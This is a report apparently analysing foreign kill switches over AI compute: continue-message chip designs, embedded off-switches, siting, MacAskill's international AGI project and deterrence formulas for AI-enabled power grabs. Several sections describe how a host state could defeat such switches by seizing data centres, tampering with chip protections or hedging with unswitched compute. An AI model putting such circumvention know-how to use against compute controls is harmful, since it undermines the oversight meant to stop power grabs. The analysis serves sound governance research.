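# Foreign kill switches over AI compute and the problem of single use

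## What is a foreign kill switch over AI compute, and who has proposed one?

A foreign kill switch over AI compute is any technical or legal means by which one state can stop another state's AI computing from working. Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems, and the data centres that hold them. The holder is the state that can stop the computing. The host is the state that has the compute on its territory, or whose government and economy depend on it. Often both are true of the same state, but a government that rents computing from data centres across a border is also a host, and the neighbour that could cut power to those data centres is a holder.

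Researchers have suggested such switches for several purposes, including making smuggled chips useless and enforcing a treaty that slows AI development. This report is about using them to deter the host's own leaders, or a faction among them, from using AI in a power grab. A power grab is an illegitimate seizure or extension of power, whether through a coup, the gradual dismantling of checks on power, or one state gaining power over others.

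### Why data centres matter in a power grab

Training a leading AI model takes hundreds or thousands of advanced chips working together. The computation used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to control AI through its hardware. Equipment on that scale needs large buildings and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide or move. About 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about a possible US–China deal on AI.

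This concentration matters because advanced AI may make it easier for a small group to take over a country. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on this risk, points out that even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could remove much of that dependence. According to the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI projects, and a coup could happen in an established democracy.

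But plotters who replace their staff with AI depend instead on the data centres that run it. An outside state that could shut down those data centres could have roughly the effect that a mass refusal by soldiers and clerks would have had before, and the plotters could not arrest the people responsible.

The argument weakens if AI stops needing large data centres. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on machines spread across several continents. Ansari is unsure whether models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones, but warns that if they do, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

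### Four ways to switch off another state's compute

Ansari rates 20 hardware controls on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering work but no new science), in need of research and development, and speculative. Three of the four kinds of switch described below are among the 20.

The simplest kill switch is a legal order to a company. The holder's government orders a cloud provider, which rents out computing over the internet, or a model provider, which sells access to its AI, to stop serving the host. The company then suspends accounts, reduces the number of chips the customer can use, or withdraws the model. Both the government and the company must act, and the government will probably be slower, because drafting an order and defending it in court may take days or much longer, while suspending an account is routine and can take minutes. Lifting the order reverses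 the cut-off. Ansari rates this method as deployable now because cloud companies already use it widely. However, a host can move to a provider in another country, and an order has no effect on machines that the host owns and runs itself.

To stop those machines, the holder needs a mechanism on the chip. Designers make the chip work only while it keeps receiving continue messages, which are coded permissions from the holder that expire after a set time. (The technical papers call them licences.) The holder shuts the chip down by letting the last permission lapse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a design study for chips that enforce rules on their own use, explains that a stop command doesn't work because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block the command.

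In the usual version, a small security processor on the chip checks the permission. When the permission expires, the chip stops or slows until it is useless. One scheme that Ansari describes drops a chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button" on AI, includes a variant that limits computation as well as time. Each permission allows a fixed number of operations, and the chip's operator has to ask a national regulator or a treaty body for more.

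The host can keep computing for up to a day after the holder's messages stop if they were sent daily, or up to a month if they were sent monthly. Shorter intervals make the switch faster but leave less time to restore contact when a cable breaks, and a host might well mistake an accidental shutdown for a deliberate one. The holder can reverse the shutdown by sending a new message. Ansari considers a version that builds on security features already in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, feasible in the near term, but says that one able to resist a hostile state with the chips in its possession still needs research and development. A host whose leaders are attempting a coup would be that kind of adversary.

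An off-switch built into the chip uses the same continue messages but spreads the check through the circuitry, so that nobody can defeat it by disabling one component. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, worked out a design on paper. Thousands of tiny "security blocks" sit among the ordinary circuits, and each one controls some small but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data. It works like this:

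1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, and its piece of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to the holder.
3. If the holder approves, it signs that number with a secret key and sends back the result.
4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has fixed in the wiring, and raises its allowance.
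5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero the block stops its piece of the chip again.

Because the random number is new every time, the host cannot record an old permission and reuse it. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and repeat this for every chip. Ansari doubts that the blocks can stay this small once engineers add defences against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage to cause errors.

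Here too the holder acts by withholding a message, waits for the allowance to run out, and can restore service later. Some related designs, however, would blow microscopic fuses when they detect tampering, permanently disabling the chip. Nobody can use this switch today. Ansari puts it in the research and development tier and cites an estimate that hardware controls of this type would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Petrie has also proposed a version in firmware (the software built into a device). It would be ready sooner because it uses security hardware that chips already have, but it would give a skilled attacker a single point to target.

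Siting means that a state places part of its compute on the territory of another state, whose government can send in police or tell the electricity company to cut the supply. It needs no special chip. With some preparation, a shutdown should take hours, and turning the power back on reverses it. A cruder variant relies on destruction, which is permanent. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a US–China deal in which the United States would build new data centres in Mongolia and China would build in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or setting off a world war. Ansari gives siting no rating. The buildings pose no technical problem, and many data centres already stand outside the country of the company that owns them. But companies build abroad for commercial reasons, and the deliberate use of location as a switch is still a proposal.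 Siting would also stop only the compute that a state has placed abroad.

### MacAskill's proposal

It is unclear why any state would let a foreign government hold a kill switch over its AI compute. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, and for that reason calls the idea speculative even where the engineering looks plausible. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate used as a model in many AI proposals, works with its members' consent and has no power to switch off a reactor remotely.

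William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes a bargain that might make the switch acceptable, and applies it to the United States, the hardest case. His note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) sketches a joint project of mainly democratic countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The note is tentative, and MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

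The project would be modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite organisation that dates from the 1960s. Its founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the chip industry; MacAskill suggests the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Votes would be based on investment, with 52 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent shared among the other founders, and the rest for later joiners and countries that keep to the rules. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

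The project would spread its data centres over the founding countries, with half of them in the United States, and fit them with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member can access. MacAskill says this is to guard against American defection, such as the US government taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. A second safeguard protects the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained AI. If the technology allows, each founder would hold an encrypted part of the weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. If both safeguards worked, a US government that broke the deal would be left with data centres on its soil that had no working chips, and parts of a model that it could not decrypt.

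In return, the United States gets money and talent from other countries, secure priority access to chips, and most of the control. MacAskill thinks if governments believed AGI was close, allies might also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment from a US that went ahead alone.

The main text leaves open whether one member could act alone. The draft treaty that MacAskill attaches does not mention the switches, but it lists enforcement of the project's agreements among the major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes. If a shutdown counted as enforcement, the United States could block it with its 52 per cent of the votes, and the switch would fail in the one case for which MacAskill wants it. So using the switch must not depend on the ordinary voting.

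A kill switch could require several governments to sign each continue message. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) discusses this kind of shared approval for large training runs and compares it to handing out vetoes. If all nine founders had to sign, any one of them could stop the project by declining. If a majority were enough, the plotters in Washington would need to keep only five signatures, including their own. Ansari rates multi-party control as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory fails to answer.

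Others have proposed switches for different purposes from MacAskill's. The pause-button scheme is meant to let governments halt dangerous AI development anywhere. Belfield would deter smuggling with chips that can lose their permission to work. The US–China deal would let each rival disable the other's new compute if the agreement collapsed, an arrangement known as mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). In MacAskill's plan, a member's allies hold the switch as a constitutional check on its government.

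### Deterrence and the single-use objection

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that makes it not worth attempting. Credibility is how likely the other side thinks you are to carry out the threat. Suppose a mother tells her son that if he ever drives the family car drunk, she will sell it. If he believes her, he stays sober and she keeps the car. But he knows she needs it to get to work, and the more the sale would hurt her, the less he believes she would go through with it.

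The single-use objection holds that a kill switch may work only once. After one shutdown, the host no longer trusts the holder, and its government has every reason to seize the data centres, bypass the shutdown mechanism, and buy or build chips that have no switch. The holder may then have nothing left to threaten with. A holder that foresees this will want to save the switch for the worst emergency and let smaller abuses pass. People plotting to take power in the host country can predict this restraint. They may decide that the holder won't respond to a gradual power grab that never looks like the worst emergency on any given day, in which case even a switch that works perfectly deters very little.

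### Who depends on whom in late 2026

Today's dependence mostly runs in the opposite direction from the one in MacAskill's plan. Ansari describes a handful of chip-producing states, above all the United States, as controlling AI hardware. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also run data centres in other countries. Washington is therefore the obvious holder of a kill switch, and many other countries host the compute. The United States does rely on foreign companies to make its chips, chiefly the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch firm ASML, which builds the machines that print the most advanced ones. But if these suppliers stopped delivering, the chips already in American data centres would keep running.

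The newest American measure also restricts supply. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the Commerce Department that controls exports, filed a rule on chips in overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting, in third countries, computing power that the United States will not let them buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, a supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there count as well. The rule applies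 wherever the data centre is located.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and further licence rules. These penalties are serious, but they don't stop chips that are already running, so a data centre in Malaysia that ignored the rule would lose its next shipment but keep the machines it has.

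American hardware efforts aim to locate chips rather than disable them. Congress is negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. The committee version examined in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would require exported chips to have some means of detecting diversion, such as location signals or periodic inspections. The chip industry's trade body called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By 1 December, Nvidia had said it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Going from tracking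 chips to disabling them is not a huge step, at least in concept. Ansari mentions a proposal for "region locking", under which a chip stops working if nobody can confirm its location.

President Trump wants American compute to stay in the United States. At a press conference on 20 November, he said that US companies could still build data centres abroad but would pay "a tremendous tax", a looser policy than the ban described in news reports that month. He also named a proposed data centre in Finland that his administration would not allow (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). There was no legal text behind the threat. He gave no details of enforcement and said that he had not yet told his own officials (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

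If it became policy, it would keep American machines out of every other government's reach, and foreign customers who rented computing from the United States instead would depend on Washington more than they do now. MacAskill's project would need an American president to do the opposite and put half of the world's most important data centres on other countries' soil.

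## Why might the switch work only once?

A kill switch can technically be used more than once. If the chips need regular "continue" messages to keep running, the holder can shut them down by withholding those messages, and can do so again later. If the switch works only once, it is because the first shutdown can end the host's trust in the holder, the host's dependence on the compute, and the secrecy about what the switch can do. The holder loses these at different speeds, and can lose one while keeping the others.

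### Trust, dependence and secrecy

Trust here means the host's belief that the holder will use the switch only for the agreed purpose. The host has reason to doubt this even before the switch is used. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a LessWrong post about the US–China deal, points out that either country could use its power over the other's compute for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain from crippling both countries' compute.

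A shutdown gives the host direct experience of that worry, but how much trust it destroys depends on who governs the host afterwards and why the holder acted. If the shutdown defeats a coup, the restored government may decide that the holder kept its word and even want the switch to stay. If the coup succeeds anyway, the new rulers are the people the holder used the switch against. If the holder acted by mistake, or to win a trade dispute, even the host government's opponents have a reason to get rid of the switch.

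Trust can return, but promises won't speed it up much. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that contracts and corporate structure can reduce a customer's exposure to American power over cloud services, but that no guarantee can put an American-owned system beyond the US government's reach. Any holder that keeps its switch has the same problem, because its promises don't remove its ability to use the switch again.

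The holder can still use the switch after losing the host's trust, because a chip that needs messages from abroad needs them whether or not its owner trusts the sender. But distrust gives the host a motive to spend money on ending that dependence. The holder will also want the host's consent to put switches in the next generation of chips, and a distrustful host is less likely to give it.

The switch is a threat only while the host depends on compute that the holder can stop. The host can end that dependence by finding other compute, which can take anything from days to decades. Dependence can return as chips age and need replacing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of where AI data centres get built, reports that companies replace chips and servers every three to six years.

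Secrecy covers whatever the holder knows about the switch and the host doesn't, such as which machines would stop, how fast, and whether a hidden mechanism exists besides the declared one. *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025) quotes Simeon Gilding, who used to run signals intelligence and offensive cyber missions at the Australian Signals Directorate. Gilding and his colleagues asked what they could do if they could direct a company that supplied 5G equipment to phone networks. They concluded that "we could be awesome, no one would know," and that anyone who did find out would be too late to reverse billions of dollars of investment.

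Openly using a hidden kill switch ends the advantage of secrecy. The shutdown is a full-scale test that shows the host which machines stop and which keep running. The host keeps that knowledge, so the holder can recover the advantage only with a new mechanism.

For deterrence, though, secrecy is probably the least valuable of the three. A switch can only deter people who know about it, so the holder has to announce it. The design of a continue-message scheme can also be public (Petrie published his), because the scheme relies on a secret key, and withholding a message reveals nothing about that key.

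### What the host does after a shutdown

The host government's quickest response is to send in the police. If the data centre is on its soil, the government could control the building and its staff within hours. How much this helps depends on the kind of switch. If a foreign company has cut off service on its own government's orders, the machines still work, and new managers might get them running again.

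Many countries host data centres run by American companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to 2024. American companies operated 48 per cent of them by investment value, and 56 per cent of those that reportedly involved AI. These figures are only a rough guide to how much foreign compute Washington might reach through orders to its own companies, because the researchers use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and could find no operator for 36 per cent of the value. Hosts might regain much of the same compute by force.

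A seized data centre would no longer receive the provider's updates, however. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive, so a version running locally falls behind once the provider withdraws. That would hurt a country's economy over a year or two, but it would matter little to plotters who expect to finish in six weeks.

If the chips need continue messages, the police will capture chips that do nothing, and even those might not be intact. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the US–China plan, says that workers in a data centre that a rival power was about to annex would presumably destroy their own chips. Foreign staff could do the same when they saw the host's police arrive.

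With siting, the host would have to send soldiers across a border. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the US–China deal, considers this possible. A state that planned to break the deal could have troops ready to fly in and defend its data centres before the rival destroyed them.

The host's engineers would meanwhile try to restore the chips. Ansari thinks a state with specialised laboratories could realistically defeat the protections on individual chips. But each chip would have to be attacked separately, and he finds it economically implausible to do this for thousands of them, even for a very capable state. A weakness shared by every chip would be far more serious, since discovering it once could let the host restore them all. Ansari worries more about a state planting such a weakness during design or manufacture than about attacks on finished chips. Restoration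 could therefore take days, if the host had prepared or got lucky, or go on for years without restoring enough chips to matter. Nobody has built these chips at scale, so there is no data to narrow that range.

The host can also draw on compute that the switch does not cover, including older chips, military and university machines, and commercial capacity that the government takes from customers. These machines are already running, so the host could move work onto them within days.

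How much compute a host has in reserve, beyond the switch's reach, depends partly on what the two sides agreed. Forethought says that under the US–China deal, each country keeps as much compute in "cold storage", where its rival can't reach it, as it had before the deal. If both sides then destroyed everything else, China would go from having about half as much compute as America to about a tenth as much. Any new chip-level switch would also leave hosts with a reserve for years, because the chips already installed don't have the switch.

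Buying replacements is slower and requires a willing seller outside the holder's influence. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip design market at 70 to 95 per cent. China's output of AI chips was probably between 1 and 4 per cent of America's in 2025, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect only 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. If Washington held the switch, a host that lost a large fleet could not replace it with Chinese chips, even if China sold the host its entire output.

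In MacAskill's plan, the host is the United States, which would have some advanced factories of its own but would still need its foreign suppliers.

New data centres take longer still. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the typical time from project approval to running chips at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Emirati figure does not account for the war with Iran, and all five exclude early land planning. Most of the delay comes from electricity. In North America, large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more. The record is 13 months, the time OpenAI took to power up the first 147 megawatts of its data centre in Abilene, Texas.

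But a host needs to wait for all this only if it has lost its buildings. After a chip-level shutdown, the grid connection, transformers and cooling remain, and workers can install new chips in the existing halls after making any changes the new equipment needs. The speed of recovery then depends largely on chip supply. If the holder has bombed the data centres, or cut the power to compute that the host placed abroad, the host may have to build on an empty site and wait for transformers, which adds roughly two to three and a half years by the estimates above.

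Building a domestic chip industry is the slowest route. China has put more than $150 billion into its industry since 2014 and still makes only a few per cent as many AI chips as the United States. The European Union set aside €43 billion to raise its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 per cent to 20 per cent by 2030. Kellerman cites an estimate that the share will reach 11.7 per cent.

Experts disagree about how close China is to the frontier. Ansari quotes one assessment that independence is "years if not decades away" and another that the newest Chinese chips approach parity with recent Western designs. Both could be right, because a country can design a good chip long before it can make the millions a host would need to replace its whole fleet.

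These figures all come from an economy that people run. Forethought argues that after an AI boom, robots could build chip factories quickly and the factories could then fill new data centres, so a holder of the switch would have to destroy the factories and the robots too. If that's right, a shutdown after such a boom, which is when people want to have the switch, would be shorter than today's construction times suggest. A partial counterargument is that robots need AI to direct them, so a host that had just lost most of its compute might not be able to run the robots that were supposed to replace that compute.

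### How long the outage lasts

The host can try to restore the stopped chips while also acquiring enough others to replace them, and only one of these efforts has to succeed. The outage therefore lasts only as long as the faster effort takes. A shutdown stops a power grab only if the outage outlasts the grab's need for compute.

Suppose the host has 100 units of compute, 70 of them under the switch, and plotters in its government need 50 to carry out their plan. The holder shuts down the 70. The remaining 30 leave the plotters 20 short. The host adds 5 units a month that the holder can't reach, so:

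time to replace = (compute needed − compute outside the switch) ÷ compute added per month = (50 − 30) ÷ 5 = 4 months

The outage would last six weeks if the host's engineers could restore the chips in that time, but four months if restoring them would take ten years.

Whether four months is enough to stop a plot depends on the plotters' deadline. If they need AI to take over the security services before an election ten weeks away, they will fail, but a president with three years left in office can wait and resume in month five.

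The length of the outage also depends heavily on the supply of 5 units a month. If the suppliers side with the holder and only 1 unit a month gets through, the outage lasts 20 months. If nothing gets through, the host can't replace its chips and has to restore them or give up. The amount of compute the plotters need can also fall. Researchers cited by Ansari find that a given level of AI performance takes less compute every year. If better software cut the need from 50 units to 40, the outage would shrink to two months.

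Suppose the plotters appear to back down after two months, and the holder turns the chips back on. By then the host has 40 units outside the switch. If the host stops building at that point, a second shutdown would leave the plotters 10 units short and hold them back for two months. If it keeps building for another two months, a second shutdown would achieve nothing.

"Single use" is a simplification, because the switch gets weaker whenever the host adds compute that the switch can't shut down, even before the switch is first used. A shutdown matters because it gives the host an urgent reason to add more.

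### Hedging before anyone uses the switch

The host can start building before a shutdown. In the example, it needs 50 units that the switch doesn't control and has 30. If it acquires another 20 beforehand, a shutdown won't interrupt the plotters at all, even though the holder can still turn off 70 units. Hedging against the switch is much cheaper than replacing everything it controls.

Governments have begun to hedge against kill switches that don't exist. Kellerman describes rumours that the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly, contains one. It doesn't, but it needs maintenance, software updates and targeting data that pass through the United States, and Washington could stop those. Kellerman connects such worries to the EU's campaign for "digital sovereignty", which includes the effort to make more of its own chips. China is working on substitutes for Nvidia's chips and ASML's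 machines.

Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by making the rival innovate faster. So the holder cannot keep the switch at full strength just by not using it, which weakens the case for saving it.

Hedging has limits because a reserve of chips loses value quickly. If the largest training runs keep doubling in size every six months, a reserve big enough for the largest run when the host bought it would cover only a sixteenth of the largest run two years later. It would then be useless to plotters who needed to train a new leading model, but it might be enough for plotters who only wanted to run a model they already had.

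An ordinary government hedges in case a foreign power bullies it. A leader planning a power grab has a stronger motive, because the switch's holder has promised to act against that plan. Such a leader would sensibly remove the switch before seizing power. Forethought describes a similar sequence for a state that secretly breaks the US–China deal. The state could disable the shutdown mechanisms on its chips, copy its AI models and research to a safe place, and prepare to defend its data centres, all before its rival noticed.

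However, removing the switch can reveal the host's plan. Ansari argues that a chip's protections do not have to withstand every attack by a state, as long as tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find, either on the chip or as a discrepancy in the register of chips. He compares this to nuclear inspections. A host that has to tamper with thousands of chips might therefore alert the holder while the switch still works on most of them. Cancelling the agreement or expelling the inspectors would be even more obvious.

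One of the better arguments for having a switch at all may be that plotters who could defeat it would still have to do something conspicuous first, while the courts, the press and the army were not yet under their control. This would warn their opponents at home as well as the switch's foreign holder.

Buying extra chips from other suppliers would be an imperfect warning, because a government that honestly fears trade blackmail also buys them, and from abroad its purchases look the same as a plotter's. Tampering with chips that a government promised to leave alone is much stronger evidence of a plot.

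A weakness shared by the chips might let someone remove the switch without the holder finding out until they try to use it. Forethought thinks checks would be especially hard to keep reliable if the cheating side could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in them.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar loss of leverage, the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls it the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments.

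Imagine a company considering a copper mine abroad. The government wants the investment and the company can go elsewhere, so the company gets low taxes and a long lease. Once the mine is dug, the company can't move it, and the government knows this. The government then raises taxes, asks for a share of the business, and in some cases takes the whole business.

A data centre's buildings and power lines fit this model well. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, warns data centre investors that a government may change its tax, energy or security rules once the money is committed and the asset can't move. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) likewise warns that if a large part of America's AI infrastructure ends up abroad, the host countries could gain leverage over the United States in a crisis, and moving it would be expensive. If data centres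 were like copper mines, a holder's power would be greatest just before construction began.

A mine can produce copper for decades, but an AI data centre needs new chips every few years and regular software updates. With a continue-message switch, it also needs permission from abroad every day or every month. IT equipment accounts for about 80 per cent of the capital spent on a data centre, according to bank research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. Most of what a host seizes, by cost, is therefore the part that goes out of date fastest.

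A fighter jet may be the closer comparison. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory make this comparison. A country that buys aircraft it can't design or build remains dependent on a supplier that can cut it off.

Some statistical evidence supports the distinction. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) used data on 563 foreign subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He found that companies and governments did bargain much as the model assumes, but that manufacturers did not suffer the built-in loss of power seen in mining and oil. Power could shift to the host where the technology was mature and the business had few links to a global network. Where technology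 kept changing and global integration was spreading, the company would lose power very slowly and might even gain it. AI chips seem to meet these conditions about as well as any product.

Kobrin's result is encouraging for a holder that has never used its switch, but harder to apply after a shutdown. A manufacturer with a changing technology has power because the host wants the next version and expects to get it if relations stay good. A holder that shuts down the host's compute puts that expectation at risk. If the host concludes that no more chips are coming, or that any new ones will be shut down in the next dispute, it has little reason to stay on good terms and a strong reason to pay for a substitute, even an inferior one.

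The holder's best hope is that no adequate substitute exists. Kellerman argues that American power to disable chips would last only as long as American companies dominate chip design, and Ansari makes a similar point about the concentration of advanced manufacturing. While that dominance lasts, a host can get through one shutdown on old machines and inferior imports, but those will wear out. It may then have to return to suppliers under the holder's control, who can refuse to sell it chips that lack a switch.

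## When should the holder save the switch, and when should it act?

A holder that may get only one shutdown has to decide whether the current crisis justifies using it. A short formula shows what the decision depends on.

### The holder's choice

A shutdown lowers a power grab's chance of success, say from 60 to 30 per cent. The drop depends mostly on how long the outage lasts. The benefit of acting is that drop multiplied by the harm the holder would suffer if the grab succeeded.

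Acting has two costs. One is immediate, such as lost trade or retaliation. The other is the value of holding back, meaning what the holder gains later from still having a working switch. The second cost counts only so far as the switch would have survived if the holder had done nothing. So the holder should act if

qH > K + rR

where

- q is how far a shutdown lowers the grab's chance of success
- H is the harm to the holder if the grab succeeds
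- K is the immediate cost of the shutdown
- R is the value of holding back
- r is the chance that the switch would still work later if the holder stood by.

To see why, let s be the grab's chance of success if the holder does nothing. A holder that stands by expects harm of sH and keeps a switch worth rR. A holder that acts expects less harm, (s − q)H, but incurs K and has no switch afterwards. Both options include sH, so it cancels when they are compared. The holder therefore doesn't need to know how likely the grab is to succeed, only how much a shutdown would lower that chance. A grab that would fail anyway, or succeed despite a shutdown, is a poor reason to use the switch.

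In an invented example, q = 0.3, K = 10 and R = 40, with harm, cost and value in the same unit. If the switch would certainly survive the holder's inaction (r = 1), the right-hand side is 50, and the harm must exceed 50 ÷ 0.3, or about 167. If the switch would certainly be lost (r = 0), the harm need only exceed 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33.

Now suppose a government is using AI to spy on opposition politicians, and success would do the holder harm of 80. A shutdown would avoid an expected harm of 24 but cause an immediate loss of 10, so a holder that could use its switch repeatedly should act. A holder that could use its switch only once should save it, because using it would mean losing another 40. The single-use objection is therefore correct in this case.

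### Grabs that would end the switch anyway

The objection is much weaker if the power grab itself threatens the switch. A leader who has taken full control of a country is unlikely to let a foreign government keep the power to turn off its AI. If the holder would lose the switch next month by not acting, saving it is pointless, and harm of 80 is well above the bar of 33.

Treisman (2004) reaches a similar exception in *Rational Appeasement*, a defence of giving way. Treisman adds limited resources to the standard models and finds that a state that fights its first challenger may be too weak to deter its second. The usual argument against giving way, that it invites the next challenger, therefore often fails. Pericles similarly advised the Athenians to abandon their land to the Spartans, because their colonies would revolt if Athens had too few troops left to send against them.

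A single-use switch is an extreme case of limited resources, because one shutdown uses up everything. Once the switch no longer works, a reputation for being willing to use it deters nobody in that host. If the holder has switches over several hosts, one shutdown would show the others that it was serious, though it would also give them a reason to hedge. But Treisman adds that giving way is never rational if the challenger means to destroy you in a single round. The same logic applies to a switch, in that restraint makes sense only if it preserves something. Losing a switch is not as bad as being destroyed, though, and at a cost of 10 the holder should still ignore a grab that threatens harm of only 20.

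Most real cases would fall between the extremes. If the holder loses the switch only when the grab succeeds, and the grab has a 60 per cent chance of success, then r is 0.4 and the harm must exceed about 87. The holder would also have to estimate r quickly and from abroad, while the plotters were presumably telling it that the switch was safe.

### What the plotters have to believe

A rule for the holder is only half of deterrence. The other half is whether the threat changes the plotters' minds. Let G be the prize, meaning what a successful grab is worth to them, and D the damage that a shutdown would do to them. If the holder does nothing, they can expect to gain sG. If it acts, their expected gain falls by qG and they also suffer D. The threat deters them if they put the chance of action above

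sG ÷ (qG + D)

With s = 0.6, G = 100, q = 0.3 and D = 50, this is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. To be deterred, the plotters must think the holder is at least 75 per cent likely to act, which is a high bar when the holder has good reason not to.

A weaker switch may not deter plotters at all. If q is 0.1 and D is 20, the formula gives 60 ÷ 30, or 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so no threat is enough. Even plotters who were certain of a shutdown would expect to come out 30 ahead. Making the threat more credible would therefore be wasted effort, and the holder would do better to strengthen the switch.

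The formula leaves out the penalty plotters face if they fail, such as prison, so it overstates how likely the holder must be to act in order to deter them. If that penalty were 50, the stronger switch would need only about a 42 per cent chance of being used, though the weaker one would still not deter them. D is also easy to overestimate, because it covers only damage that the plotters care about. A general who expects to take power within days may not care if a shutdown wrecks the host's economy.

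The two formulas are linked because the plotters have to guess whether the holder will act under its rule. Suppose the grab would do the holder harm of 150, and the plotters know everything except R, the value the holder places on its switch. They consider every value from 0 to 80 equally likely. If the grab leaves the switch alone, the holder acts only when R is below 35, so the plotters put the chance of action at 44 per cent and go ahead. If the grab has a 50 per cent chance of ending the switch, the holder acts whenever R is below 70. The chance of action rises to about 88 per cent, above the 75 per cent needed to deter the plotters, so they don't attempt the grab.

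This gives plotters an odd incentive to protect the switch. The safer it seems, the longer the holder will save it, so plotters should let the inspectors in, praise the agreement and postpone any tampering.

### Weapons that may not survive their use

Intelligence services have long had to choose between using a resource now and saving it for later. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) studies resources such as double agents and cracked codes, which an enemy may discover once you act on the information they provide. The best-known example is Ultra, Britain's reading of German codes in the Second World War. When Axelrod wrote, historians were arguing over whether Britain had let the air raid on Coventry succeed in order to protect the secret.

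Axelrod illustrates the problem with a dice game in which the roll sets the stakes and waiting for a good roll costs money. On average, the best policy, using the resource on any roll of three or more, earns $8.25. Using it on the first roll, whatever the number, earns $7. Holding out for a six loses $3, so waiting for the highest stakes is worse than not waiting at all.

In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) adapted the model to flaws in an enemy's software, which the enemy may repair at any time. They describe a weapon by two probabilities. Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work next year if you don't use it. Stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work next year if you do. The user knows what is at stake today and how often higher or lower stakes tend to occur, but not when they will occur. The best policy is again to use the weapon whenever the stakes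 reach a certain threshold.

In slightly different letters from theirs, the weapon's value is

V = uA ÷ [1 − wP + uw(P − S)]

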